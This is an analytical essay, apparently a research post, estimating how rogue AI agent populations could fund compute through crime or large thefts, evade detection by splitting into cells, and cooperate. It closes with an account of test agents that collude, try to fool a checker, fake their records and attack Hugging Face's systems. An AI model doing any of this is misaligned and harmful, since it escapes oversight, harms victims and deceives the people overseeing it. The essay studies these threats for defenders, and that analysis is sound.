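Americans reported losing $20.9 billion to internet crime in 2025, 26% more than the year before, according to the FBI's annual report, which Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026) summarises. Fraud accounted for $17.7 billion. Losses involving cryptocurrency, which overlap with the fraud figure, rose from $9.2 billion in 2024 to $11.3 billion in 2025, according to CU Times' *New FBI Report Shows Internet Crimes Continued to Soar in 2025* (2026).

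These are the victims' losses. Criminals end up with less, because banks freeze some of the payments and money launderers take a cut. But the FBI counts only reported losses, and CyberScoop notes that an unknown number of victims never report theirs. Crime against people in other countries would add a lot more. Sourbut's figure of trillions of dollars a year is an estimate of damage, so it shouldn't be added to this total. Much of the damage from a cyberattack is repair work and lost business, which give criminals no income.

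The FBI also counted scams involving AI for the first time. It received 22,364 complaints, with losses of almost $893 million, according to Security Boulevard's *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List* (2026). This is about 4% of all reported losses. The true share may be higher, since any criminal can use AI and victims often can't tell whether a message came from a person or a program. The average loss was about $40,000. If all the money reached the agents, 140 such scams a year would cover the $5.6 million rent on 160 H100s.

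Earning hundreds of millions of dollars would be much harder. One per cent of the losses that Americans reported is $209 million, and a population that took that much would be among the most successful criminal enterprises in the world. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that ransomware victims worldwide paid about $814 million in 2024, which was shared among many gangs. The operator of 911 S5, a botnet that the US Justice Department broke up in 2024, made about $99 million in roughly four years by selling access to his victims' internet connections.

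A tenth of a per cent, or $21 million a year, seems a more plausible guess for a newcomer that does well. Established gangs have the same open-weight models, along with money launderers they trust and human members who can walk into a bank. Banks and email providers will also use AI to catch fraud. Rogue agents would have some advantages, since they work day and night and can't be imprisoned. It's hard to say how much these would help, but I see no reason to expect them to multiply a newcomer's share by a hundred.

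### Computing power that somebody else pays for

Thieves don't pay rent for hardware, so their computing power depends on how much of it they could take and keep. Epoch AI measures the world's AI chips in H100-equivalents, so a chip that can do 2.3 times as many operations a second as an H100 counts as 2.3 (*AI Chip Sales*). Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, though perhaps only 12 to 16 million were already running, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the stock grows 2.6 times in a year, which suggests more than 40 million by autumn 2026.

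A rogue population would need very little of this stock. One frontier-class copy needs 160 GPUs, or 0.0008% of the stock at the end of 2025, and 10,000 agents need 16,000 GPUs, or 0.08%. The best-known AI companies used less than half of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceXAI together used about 6 million. Cloud companies, smaller developers and firms that use AI to recommend videos or choose advertisements had much of the rest, and some of them probably guard their chips less carefully.

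But somebody is usually using those chips. At $3.99 an hour each, 160 H100s rent for more than $15,000 a day, and a customer who has paid for them will complain if they slow down. Taking one eight-GPU machine from each of 20 owners would be less noticeable, but the agents would then need fast connections between 20 data centres to run the 10-trillion-parameter model. It would be much easier to run a separate copy of Kimi on each machine.

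Cryptojacking is a poor guide to how much of this hardware criminals could control. Mining a cryptocurrency consists of guessing numbers, which each machine can do by itself, so a cryptojacker can use thousands of slow computers that don't communicate with one another. A large model needs a lot of fast memory in one place, or machines that constantly exchange results.

Stolen accounts avoid the need for hardware to run models and may be the cheapest way for a small population to get frontier-class capability. Suppose a company has 1,000 engineers who each use $300 worth of tokens a day. Ten rogue agents with a stolen key would add only 1% to its bill if each used as much as an engineer. A thousand agents would double the bill, and the company would presumably investigate. The population would also have to keep replacing keys that AI companies cancelled.

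### Why household devices are a poor substitute

Botnets contain far more machines than any rogue population would need. 911 S5 had hijacked computers at more than 19 million internet addresses. If each address were one computer doing a trillion operations a second, a generous assumption for a cheap device, together they would match about 19,000 H100s. That is 0.1% of the chips sold by the end of 2025 and about 1% of what OpenAI was using.

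At the efficiency of a data centre, those computers could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about eight months. In practice they would be far less efficient, mainly because of the connections between them.

Zhou and Freeman needed 15 TV boxes to run a 26-billion-parameter model. At the same ratio, a 10-trillion-parameter model would need about 5,800 boxes. The calculation for each token has to pass through all of them in order. If each step over the internet takes 20 milliseconds, a token takes almost two minutes and a thousand-word plan takes nearly two days. Many agents could use different parts of the chain at once, so the total output might be respectable, but each agent would still be extremely slow. The chain would also break whenever someone switched off one of the boxes, unless the agents kept spares ready.

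Training is harder than running the model. In ordinary training, machines work on different batches of data and repeatedly combine their results into one update of the weights. If several chains of 5,800 boxes trained the same model, each box would hold about 1.7 gigabytes of it and have to send an update of that size to its counterparts in the other chains. This would take more than 11 minutes on a home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second, so a run with 50,000 updates would spend over a year on these transfers alone. The boxes would also need several times as much memory, because training stores extra numbers for every parameter.

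The agents could combine their updates less often, which would save most of this time but might make the training less effective. They would also have to avoid disturbing the boxes' owners, since a box that uploaded at full speed all day would send 216 gigabytes and disrupt its owner's video calls.

Household devices could help rogue AIs hide or launch attacks, but even with millions of hijacked televisions, the AIs would still need a few hundred good GPUs.

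### Which costs crime could meet

The table compares the bills with the $20.9 billion that Americans reported losing in 2025. The bills are calculated at $3.99 per GPU-hour, on the assumption that 100 agents share each copy of the frontier-class model.

| What the population pays for | Cost | Share of reported US losses |
|---|---|---|
| One frontier-class copy for a year | $5.6 million | 0.03% |
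| 10,000 agents on such copies for a year | $560 million | 2.7% |
| One training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations | $450 million | 2.1% |
| A leading developer's research computing for a year | about $20 billion | about 96% |

Crime could pay for one copy of a frontier-class model. With $21 million a year, a rogue population could rent hardware for three such copies running about 300 agents, or for about 1,100 agents on Kimi. To run 10,000 frontier-class agents, it would have to earn more than nearly any criminal group has so far, or steal most of its computing power.

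A rogue AI population could just conceivably pay for a training run if it saved for years or committed one enormous theft. Finding the money might be easier than finding 47,000 connected GPUs that it could use without questions from their owner. Keeping pace with Anthropic's spending is out of reach, because the agents would need nearly all the proceeds of internet crime in the United States, and four times as much a year later if that spending kept quadrupling.

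These sums are a useful check on more dramatic forecasts. *Rogue Replication Timeline*, a fictional scenario, has about 100,000 rogue AIs by November 2026 and a million in early 2027, most of them earning money. At $19,000 each, a million agents would cost $19 billion a year. Crime alone could hardly pay for that, although in the story some agents also do legal work, and states or private owners give others money to start with. The scenario is more convincing about research, where its rogue AIs can adjust their models and improve the software around them but lack the computing power for much more. They get a better model only when somebody else steals one and sells it.

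## Single large thefts as sudden jumps in wealth

A population could also get rich in a day through a single theft. On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.36 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, according to TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance in the Largest Hack* (2026). At the prices in the last section, that would pay for 10,000 frontier-class agents for 11 years, 14 training runs of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or as much research computing as a leading developer uses in almost four months. A population that earned $1.75 million in its first month and 10% more each month after that would need just over five years to collect as much.

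The thieves were North Korean hackers, not AIs, but their record shows that past income is a poor guide to the size of the next theft. Greig (2026), in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, reports that, according to Chainalysis, the average loss from a North Korean attack in 2026 was $185 million. Binance lost more than 30 times that. Chainalysis counts over $13 billion in losses to suspected North Korean hacks from 2021 through 2026, nearly half of it from Binance.

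A rogue population with $6 billion might pass several thresholds at once, depending on how much of the money it could spend and how quickly.

### What thieves have managed to keep

The table shows how much of the stolen money was left after banks and token issuers had blocked what they could and some had gone back to its owners. It doesn't subtract the cost of laundering.

| Theft | Amount taken or attempted | Left to the thieves |
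|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh Bank, 2016 | $951 million | about $66 million (7%) |
| Poly Network, 2021 | about $610 million | almost nothing |
| Bybit, 2025 | about $1.5 billion | about $1.4 billion (96%) |
| Bitget, 2026 | $387.5 million | about $387 million (99.9%) |
| Binance, 2026 | $6.36 billion | about $3.5 billion (55%) |

The Bangladesh Bank hackers sent payment orders to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where Bangladesh's central bank had an account. The New York Fed did not carry out most of the orders, partly because some of them contained the word "Jupiter", which also appeared on a sanctions list. Of the money it did send, $20 million came back after a bank noticed a misspelt name. The other $81 million went to the Philippines, much of it to casinos, and the authorities there recovered about $15 million.

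Poly Network, a service for moving cryptocurrency between blockchains, recovered nearly all the stolen funds within about two weeks. The hacker claimed to have carried out the theft for fun. Tom Robinson of Elliptic, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, took the case as a sign that cashing out stolen coins is extremely difficult.

The hackers who robbed Bybit, another exchange, in February 2025 had less difficulty laundering the money. When the FBI blamed North Korea five days later, they had already laundered about 20% of the stolen ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, according to CryptoSlate's *FBI confirms North Korea-backed Lazarus hackers stole $1.5 billion from Bybit*. They converted nearly all the rest within another week or so. Two months after the theft, Bybit's chief executive said that investigators could still trace more than two-thirds of the money, but only about 4%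 was frozen.

The Binance thieves lost a much larger share because much of what they took was in stablecoins, tokens that an issuer promises to redeem for a dollar each and can freeze remotely. Issuers froze about $2.85 billion, according to The Express Tribune's *Binance says 'withdrawal recovery work' complete after $6.3 billion crypto heist* (2026). Ether and bitcoin have no issuer who could freeze them. When thieves robbed the exchange Bitget a few weeks earlier, they swapped almost everything into currencies like these, and issuers froze only $318,000, as White notes in *Bitget crypto exchange hacked for $388 million, pauses withdrawals*. Rogue agents that chose their targets carefully might therefore keep far more than the 55% that the Binance thieves kept.

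Rogue AIs would still lose some of the stolen money when converting it, because selling a large amount of one currency pushes its price down. The thief who took $477 million from the exchange FTX in 2022 lost $31 million to a freeze and significant sums to bad prices, according to Blockworks' *Security firms track FTX exploiter through Bitcoin mixer*. The problem is worse with obscure tokens. White's *Single attacker steals $2.25 million from three crypto projects* describes a thief who created new tokens for himself but earned very little from them because he crashed their prices.

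North Korea's hackers avoid some of these problems by handing the money to Chinese launderers almost immediately, for a lump sum or a percentage. Michael Barnhart, a researcher who tracks them, told Greig that the launderers bear the whole risk of a freeze. Rogue agents could try the same deal, but they would have trouble doing anything about a launderer who kept the money.

Laundering billions also takes time. Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026) reports that $2.35 billion was still in wallets linked to the attack more than three weeks after the Binance theft, so the thieves could have passed on about $1.2 billion by then. They sent some of their bitcoin through coinjoins, which combine several people's payments so that outsiders can't easily tell whose coins went where. CoinLab's *Binance hackers mix 2,310 BTC ($149M) through coinjoins* (2026) reports that about 90% of this mixing took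 place in four days, or roughly $34 million a day. At that rate, mixing $3.5 billion would take more than three months.

Waiting also cost the thieves money. By 7 November, they had converted about $175 million into roughly 2,300 bitcoin, according to EconoTimes' *Elliptic Traces $175 Million in Binance Theft Into Bitcoin (BTC)* (2026). About two weeks later, that much bitcoin was worth $149 million.

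Better software might not speed up the laundering much, because the Binance money was already moving to a new wallet every 25 seconds, through about 12,000 wallets in all. Robinson described the process as "on autopilot" but thought it was ordinary automation with people overseeing it, not an AI agent.

### From stolen money to running agents

What a theft adds to a population's computing power depends on three quantities: the amount stolen, *L*; the fraction the agents can eventually spend, *f*; and the amount they can spend on computing each year without anyone noticing, *r*. After *t* years, they can have spent at most

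the smaller of *L* × *f* and *r* × *t*.

Suppose a rogue population had carried out the Binance theft and lost the same 45% to freezes. If launderers took a fifth of the rest, the fraction the agents kept, *f*, would be 0.44, and they would have $2.8 billion.

Suppose a cloud provider questions any new customer who rents more than two machines with eight GPUs each, and the agents can keep 200 accounts open under different names. They could then rent 3,200 GPUs for about $112 million a year, enough to run about 5,900 agents on Kimi K2.6. At that rate the money would last 25 years.

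The Bitget theft was one-sixteenth the size, but after the same cut for launderers it would leave about $310 million, enough to last nearly three years. During that time the population would be no larger with Binance's money than with Bitget's, because how much it could rent unnoticed would limit its growth in both cases.

The 200-account figure is invented, and nobody knows the real limit. With 2,000 accounts, the population could reach 59,000 agents and would spend $2.8 billion in two and a half years. But GPUs are scarce, so even 3,200 might be hard to find. Scattered small accounts would also be useless for training a frontier-class model.

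A large theft might do more for a population's survival than for its growth. In the last section's break-even example, an agent had to earn $5,700 a month to cover its own costs and its share of the population's losses. A population of 1,000 such agents would spend $68 million a year, so $2.8 billion could keep it at that size for about 40 years without any earnings. Defenders could no longer rely on the agents running out of money and would have to find them or cut off their access to hardware.

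### Whether governments would stop the thieves

A theft this large brings a response that ordinary fraud does not. The US Secret Service says its investigators identified and froze stolen funds within minutes of the Binance hack. Two weeks later, prosecutors had court permission to seize or restrain more than $1.2 billion, as Greig (2026) reports in *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft*. By 23 November, American officials had helped freeze, seize or return over $2.9 billion, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026).

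This response was fast and effective against the money but did much less to the thieves. The FBI blames the same group for the Bybit theft, and the response to that theft didn't prevent an even larger one 20 months later. *It's always North Korea* (White, 2026) attributes almost every cryptocurrency theft of this size to North Korea. One reason may be that North Korea has nuclear weapons and will not hand over its hackers.

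Rogue agents would have no such protection. Their servers would be in countries they didn't control, and a government that believed AIs had stolen billions of dollars would probably search for the machines as well as the money. It could also make cloud providers check their customers more carefully. If this reduced the number of usable accounts in the example from 200 to 20, the population would shrink to about 590 agents, even if it still had billions of dollars.

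But governments would first have to realise that AIs were responsible. People suspected North Korea within hours of the Binance theft, before the firms that trace cryptocurrency had commented. That suspicion seems to have been right, but if people made the same assumption about a theft by AIs, it could protect a rogue population for a while. Rogue agents could also destroy their tools and traces as they went, as the Binance attackers did.

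The agents could attract less attention by stealing less. Since they couldn't quickly spend $2.8 billion, a few thefts of Bitget's size might suit them better. So the response to very large thefts is a good reason to doubt that a population would become powerful suddenly, but a weaker reason to expect it to stay poor.

### Stolen weights

Agents that run on a model's private weights already have something valuable, even if they have no money. In *Rogue AGI embodies valuable intellectual property*, Xu and Shulman (2021) compare such a system to a hedge-fund employee who leaves with the firm's trading strategies and can sell them to a competitor. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work humans can.) They argue that the weights would be worth a moderate fraction of the market for similarly powerful models. A tenth of a $200 billion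 market, for example, would be $20 billion, over three times what the Binance thieves took. They expect the market to become much larger, so that a rogue AGI would hold a non-trivial fraction of the world's wealth.

This doesn't apply to agents that run on open-weight models, because nobody would pay for a file that anyone can download. Even with private weights, $20 billion is the value to someone who can use them openly, and a rogue seller would probably get much less. A company that bought them would risk a lawsuit or prosecution, and its customers might recognise the model. The seller could also keep a copy and sell it to the company's competitors. The price would fall quickly as other developers caught up.

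It's also hard to think of a suitable buyer. The companies that could pay $20 billion are mostly leading developers, which already have comparable models. Smaller developers such as Z.ai would benefit more but can't afford it, and it would make little sense to pay many times their research budget for a model they had to hide. A government might have the money and the motive, though it might prefer seizing the weights to paying for them.

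In a comment on Xu and Shulman's post, Donald Hobson objected that the developer would start with 100 to 1,000,000 times as many resources as the rogue copy. If the copy doubled its resources relative to the developer's every year, it would take almost seven years to close a 100-fold gap and 20 years to close a million-fold one. Hobson thought the copy could end up with a substantial share only if the developer faced a very large "alignment tax", the extra cost of making its own AIs do what it wants.

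The agents might gain more by using stolen weights than by selling them. If a stolen model cut the critical population size from 463 to 90, as a modest improvement does in Crawley and Tanaka's example, a population of 100 would start growing without first adding agents or earning money. Nobody can freeze a copied file the way an issuer can freeze a stablecoin. But 100 agents on a frontier-class model need about 160 fast GPUs, and a population that had been running on household devices would have to get access to those before it could use the stolen weights.

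## Growth against concealment

Getting access to 160 fast GPUs would also make the agents easier to find. The chip seller, the electricity supplier and whoever pays the bill, willingly or not, could all notice them. Each added agent makes the population stronger but also gives these people more to notice.

Suppose frontier-class agents rent their hardware and pay for it with scams of about $40,000 each, the average in the FBI's figures on scams involving AI. A population of 100 agents needs 140 victims a year. A population of 10,000 needs 14,000 victims, almost two-thirds of the number of AI scam complaints the FBI received in 2025. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, so the chips for 100 agents use about 112 kilowatts and those for 10,000 use 11 megawatts, as much as roughly 9,000 American homes.

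In the 2024 debate, Greenblatt argued that rogue agents would have a vast supply of fairly skilled labour, an advantage no human organisation has ever had. Ngo replied that the more labour they had, the easier they would be to detect and shut down.

### Whether larger populations lose a larger share

Ngo is right only if the share of agents caught rises with the size of the population; it isn't enough that a larger population leaves more clues. If defenders catch 20% of the agents every month regardless of their number, the losses lower the growth rate of 10,000 agents no more than that of 100, so detection doesn't limit how large the population can grow.

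There are good reasons to expect a rogue AI population to become harder to hide as it grows. Police are more likely to notice a pattern when 2,000 victims tell the same story than when two victims complain to different forces. Governments also assign more investigators to bigger problems. Agents that work together have to communicate, so defenders who find one may be able to trace others.

But the loss rate could also fall as a population grows. A team that can shut down 50 agents a month removes half of a population of 100 but only 0.5% of a population of 10,000. Some animals survive this way, by producing more young at once than predators can eat. The loss rate rises only if defenders' efforts grow faster than the population. This seems likely when people first realise they have a problem, but less likely once there are more agents than the police can handle. Greenblatt acknowledged that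 defenders would have AI labour too, but he didn't know which side would gain more from it. He thought a complete defence might require steps that organisations would refuse to take.

### A population that limits itself

Crawley and Tanaka keep the loss rate constant in their growth equation, but they call a loss rate that depends on size a natural extension. As an illustration, take the parameters from their worked example, in which 16 agents succeed 10% of the time and the collaboration gain is 0.035. Let each success add one new agent for every existing one, and let the loss rate start at 20% and rise by one percentage point for every 1,000 agents. In each period the population then changes by the fraction

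*p*(*N*) − (0.20 + *N*/100,000).

The slope is invented, since nobody has measured how the detection of rogue agents depends on their number.

| Agents | Success rate | Loss rate | Change per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15.6% | 20.1% | −4.5% |
| about 570 | 20.6% | 20.6% | 0 |
| 2,600 | 24.7% | 22.6% | +2.1% |
| about 7,400 | 27.4% | 27.4% | 0 |
| 20,000 | 29.9% | 40.0% | −10.1% |

A population of fewer than about 570 agents dies out. A larger one grows, quickly at first and then more slowly, until it settles near 7,400. At that size it still adds about 2,000 agents every period, but its growth has raised its losses to the same number.

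A self-limiting population can still be very hard to eliminate. If a raid removed half of the 7,400 agents, the population would recover to 6,000 in about 34 periods. To eliminate it, defenders would have to remove more than 92% of the agents in a short time or permanently raise the loss rate.

The ceiling doesn't depend on cooperation. If each agent worked alone and succeeded 25% of the time, there would be no critical size, but growth would stop at 5,000.

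Changing the assumptions moves both numbers:

| Change to the illustration | Dies out below | Settles near |
|---|---|---|
| No change | about 570 | about 7,400 |
| Loss rate rises half as fast | about 510 | about 19,700 |
| Loss rate rises twice as fast | about 860 | about 2,000 |
| 16 agents succeed 15% of the time instead of 10% | about 94 | about 12,700 |
| Loss rate starts at 25% instead of 20% | every population dies out | none |

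The last row is encouraging for defenders. With a constant loss rate of 25%, a population of more than about 2,900 could still grow. If the loss rate also rises with size, a starting rate of just over 22% makes every population shrink. So does a steeper rise, of more than one percentage point for every 457 agents.

The ceiling disappears if the loss rate stops rising soon enough. If defenders can remove at most 25% of the agents per period, however many there are, the population passes 5,000 and keeps growing, because larger teams succeed more often while the loss rate stays the same. Any limit below about 27% removes the ceiling. At a limit of 30%, the population still settles near 7,400, but it would keep growing if it jumped above 21,000. A very large theft might pay for such a jump, provided the agents could find the hardware.

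### Separate cells

Wijk's idea of dividing the agents into dozens or hundreds of separate cells is an answer to the detection argument, because whatever exposes one cell need not expose the rest. He also thought each installation would use too little electricity to be tracked down easily. If he is right, the loss rate depends on the size of each cell, not the whole population. Ten cells could then each settle near 7,400 agents, for a total of 74,000.

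Suppose defenders have a 5% chance each month of finding any particular cell. A population in a single cell has less than a 5% chance of lasting five years. If it is split into 100 cells that defenders have to find one by one, there is a 99% chance that at least one lasts that long, even if the agents never replace a lost cell.

But suppose defenders also have a 1% chance each month of discovering something all the cells have in common, such as a habit of the model they run. The chance of such a discovery within five years is 45%, whether there are 100 cells or 1,000. Dividing the population helps only to the extent that the cells differ, and copies of one model start out with the same habits. Countermeasures could also affect every cell at once, even if no cell led investigators to another. For example, people might respond to 74,000 rogue agents by making every cloud provider check its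 customers.

Cells are also expensive for agents that need large teams. In the illustration, a cell of fewer than 570 agents dies out, so 100 self-sustaining cells need at least 57,000 agents. Running that many on Kimi K2.6 would cost about $1.1 billion a year, or $19,000 per agent. The cells could be smaller if they shared their discoveries, but then they would have to communicate, which gives defenders links to follow. The cells might also stop pursuing the same goals. Hundreds of small cells therefore make sense mainly for agents capable enough to succeed in small teams, and such agents would be dangerous even without cells.

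### Evidence from criminal groups

In 2007, the criminologist Carlo Morselli and colleagues described the same problem in human groups as a trade-off between efficiency and security (recounted in Manzi and Calderoni, 2026, *A simulation approach to assess law enforcement intervention impact*). A closely connected group can coordinate quickly but is more exposed to the police. The balance depends partly on how soon the group has to act. Researchers have often contrasted drug gangs, which have to keep selling, with terrorists, who may spend years preparing one attack, but later studies have not consistently found such a clear divide. Rogue agents with rent to pay would, like drug gangs, have to keep earning money.

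Baccara and Bar-Isaac (2008) point out in *How to organize crime* that sharing information can also strengthen trust within a criminal group. In their model, the trade-off between trust and secrecy can lead to either a hierarchy or a set of cells. Lindelauf, Borm and Hamers (2009), in *The influence of secrecy on the communication structure of covert networks*, used game theory to find the communication pattern that best balances secrecy and coordination. If all members are equally exposed, the best pattern is either one in which everyone talks to everyone or a star, in which everyone talks only to a central member. With 100 members, the first pattern has 4,950 links and the star has 99, so the star is better when outsiders can easily detect links.

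The answer changes if a member's place in the network affects the risk of exposure, since a star depends heavily on its centre. *The Influence of Secrecy on the Communication Structure of Covert Networks* (2008), an earlier version of the same work, finds that cell-like networks are best in that case, which supports Wijk's idea in theory. In practice, covert networks vary a good deal in structure, as the sociologist Nick Crossley notes, so the trade-off doesn't force them all into one form.

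Manzi and Calderoni tested the trade-off in a computer simulation based on a police investigation of a drug-trafficking group in Naples. Some simulated groups favour efficiency and others favour security. Without major police action, about 85% of the efficient groups last five years, but fewer than half of the secure ones do. When the police arrest 20% of every group's members once, 36% of the efficient groups and 15% of the secure ones survive. In a more realistic version, caution also makes police action rarer and later. The secure groups then do better, except when each round of arrests removes only 10% of the members.

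About 97% of the simulated groups that collapsed did so for economic reasons, though arrests had often caused their financial trouble. Hiding could similarly bankrupt a rogue AI population. In the earlier example, agents that each earn $5,700 a month can just replace monthly losses of 20%. If hiding takes up a tenth of an agent's earning time, its income falls to $5,130. After running costs, each agent can then pay for only 0.086 new agents a month. Hiding is therefore worthwhile only if it cuts the monthly loss rate from 20% to below 8.6%.

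Bouchard and Ouellet (2011), in *Is small beautiful?*, studied 112 jailed men who had dealt drugs in the previous three years. They found no relation between the size of a dealer's organisation and how long he stayed out of prison, though men with larger core networks of criminal contacts lasted longer. This counts against a simple link between size and detection. But the sample leaves out dealers the police never caught, so it can't be used to determine whether the most successful dealers had stayed small.

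### Large and small botnets

Botnets are a closer comparison in some ways, because they consist of software that spreads. One of the longest-lived, Sality, began as a virus in 2003 and later became a botnet whose machines communicated directly with one another. *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that its operator had access to as many as a million machines at its peak. *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted* (Martin, 2026) reports that just over 15,000 were left when American and European authorities disrupted it on 31 August 2026.

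Sality survived both as a very large botnet and as a fairly small one, so staying small can't fully explain its survival. Its design probably mattered more. It had no central server for the police to seize, and its infections kept renewing themselves without any effort by the operator, as CrowdStrike told Cybersecurity Dive. But its machines shared a weakness, because they all used the same method to stay in touch. CrowdStrike put false information into the lists they used to find one another, and they lost contact with the operator. The police work that ended the botnet went back to 2017 (Kapko, 2026, *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*).

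Sality's known earnings were also tiny. Martin reports CrowdStrike's estimate that the operator stole at least $150,000, mostly during the last eight years, by swapping the addresses in cryptocurrency payments. That was enough to support one criminal with few expenses, though the operator may have had other income. The same amount would rent a machine with eight H100s for about six months.

A much smaller network can attract the police if it does more harm. In November 2026, American authorities announced that they had removed malware called Gootloader from more than 100 servers. They blamed it for ransomware attacks on at least 44 victims in the United States (Phillips, 2026, *Justice Department strips malware blamed for US cyberattacks*). Size alone can hardly explain that response, since Sality had about 150 times as many machines even at the end.

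Police action isn't always final, either. Authorities from several countries acted together in 2021 against Emotet, which Eurojust, the EU's agency for cooperation between prosecutors, called the world's most dangerous malware. Emotet later returned, and ITPro's *Europol takes down 'dangerous' Emotet botnet* links to a report of another resurgence after a three-month break.

These cases suggest that a rogue population's loss rate would depend on the agents' behavior as well as their number. Agents that did little harm might reach a higher ceiling than the one in the illustration, if they could still earn enough to get there.

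### How AI agents differ from gangs and botnets

A computer can belong to a botnet while doing almost nothing, but one that runs a capable model needs a lot of memory and uses its GPU heavily, so its owner is more likely to notice. Defenders who seize a running agent might also be able to read its stored notes. If they identify the model, they can run it thousands of times to learn how it behaves, which police can't do with a person they arrest.

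Other differences favour the agents. The threat of prison doesn't deter them, and they can change their methods. CrowdStrike had to reverse-engineer Sality's software before it could cut the machines off, and that software couldn't redesign itself in response. A population of agents might notice that its members were disappearing and find another way to communicate.

Agents could also multiply much faster than a gang. Without major police action, Manzi and Calderoni's simulated groups grew from about 40 members to just over 70 in five years, whereas the agents in Palisade's tests could make a working copy in under an hour. The simulated police were most effective when they acted early, before the groups had consolidated. Rogue agents might pass that early stage before anyone had opened an investigation.

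### Staying small and waiting

A rogue population could also put off growing until somebody released a better open-weight model. In the illustration, a model that lets 16 agents succeed 15% of the time cuts the critical size from 570 to 94. A population of 100 that had been slowly dying out would then start to grow towards 12,700. Agents that had depended on a hosted model, whose provider could watch them and cut them off, might also no longer need it. And after a few quiet years, people might conclude that rogue agents were harmless and not worth pursuing.

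But the agents would have to last that long. In the illustration, 100 agents that keep trying to add others fall to about 52 after 12 periods. If they only hide, they may lose fewer members, but they replace none. If 1,000 agents wait for two years, 292 are left at a loss rate of 5% a month, and about five at 20% a month.

Waiting also costs money. Renting one machine that can run Kimi costs about $560,000 over two years, and to earn that much the agents would need victims or customers, who might become suspicious. The agents could avoid the rent by storing copies of the weights and running nothing, but then the population couldn't look for a better model or respond when someone deletes the files. It would also gradually lose whatever access it had as owners replaced machines, fixed flaws and changed passwords.

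Defenders would get better models too, and often sooner, because the leading developers' models are usually ahead of open-weight ones. In the illustration, defenders could bring the critical size back up to about 570 by raising the starting loss rate from 20% to about 24.4%. So waiting helps the agents only if new models help attackers more than they help defenders. That may be true on old machines that nobody updates, but it's much less likely in well-run data centres, which have most of the useful hardware.

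A population already near its ceiling could use the same new model, and would have thousands of agents ready to take advantage of it. Waiting therefore makes most sense for a population that is too small to grow, or one that expects a crackdown if it tries. But the small population is also the most likely to disappear before the better model arrives.

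## Whether copies would work together and keep the same goals

A population of thousands gains little from its size unless its members work together. Karnofsky assumes that the hundreds of millions of AIs in his scenario would cooperate, and Crawley and Tanaka's critical population size exists only if the agents pool their efforts. If 10,000 rogue agents each pursue their own ends, they are more like many separate, minor threats than one large one, and some of them will compete for the same GPUs.

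Copies of one model have some advantages over a human gang in working together. They start with the same weights, so they tend to draw the same conclusions from the same evidence and can often guess what another copy means. They also lack the rival careers, families and reputations that may lead a gang member to inform on his friends in return for a shorter sentence. If a copy's goal is some change in the world, it may not matter which copy brings the change about.

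Copies with the same weights don't necessarily have the same goals. Two copies told to fill different bank accounts are rivals, even if they think alike. After a month apart, they will also have different memories. Someone may have retrained one of them, and neither can look inside the other to check.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The main real-world example of collective action by AI agents is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent must use a particular flaw to break into a practice program and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each in its own closed environment, and switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran an internal research model that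 OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Most or all of the others ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available.

Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed with one another were among those 198.

The agents' habit of leaving each other messages dated back to their training. In May, an agent that couldn't get a file it needed left a note asking for it in a shared store of software packages. Other agents found such notes the next day and began adding their own. OpenAI thinks the habit grew out of the agents' training in official teamwork, and that later training reinforced it. In late June, OpenAI staff noticed agents using the store as a message board, but the responders on duty advised that the test didn't need to stop.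 The agents' traffic crashed the store on 4 July. OpenAI replaced it, which erased the messages, and restarted the tests on 7 July.

On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found a new way to post messages in the store and asked the others for ideas. Within three hours of its first message, 53 agents had posted more than 1,000 messages. Some expressed excitement at discovering other agents.

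According to Greenblatt, who helped investigate the attack, the agents worked out within about four hours how to generate the correct flag for any task. They could have submitted it for full marks, but they had read a paper about the test and expected a checker to go through each agent's record and fail any agent that had obtained its flag the wrong way. Hundreds of agents therefore spent days trying to fool a checker that OpenAI wasn't using. They built easier versions of the practice programs, learned to fake parts of their own records and tried to find out how the scoring worked.

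One agent did much of the organising. It had the same task as the agent that started the board but a larger computing budget, so the earlier agent handed over its notes. While active, the new organiser sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. Some experiments were likely to end the run of the agent that tried them. Recruiters looked for and pressed volunteers among agents that had little budget left, or that had already seen the flag and so expected to fail. One agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated, then concluded that sacrificing its run was rational.

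The attack grew out of this search for information about the scoring. Between 10 and 13 July, agents used login details they had found online, along with flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to take private data and gain control of some of the company's machines. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. Many noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One justified carrying on with "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

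At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same moment. By early that morning, all 11 of the attack's leading coordinators were gone. Wijk thinks some outside process probably killed the agents but doesn't know which. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July, about five days after the first message. OpenAI noticed only on 19 July, when agents' activity in its own systems set off an alert, and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work with that family of models and locked away the weights. On 29 July it found one more version still running.

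### How united the agents were

The agents cooperated more readily than most strangers would. They understood messages so terse that outsiders could hardly read them, perhaps because they were copies of the same or similar models doing similar work. They mostly shared what they found even when sharing didn't help with their own tasks, and the investigators saw no sign of agents using others' work without contributing.

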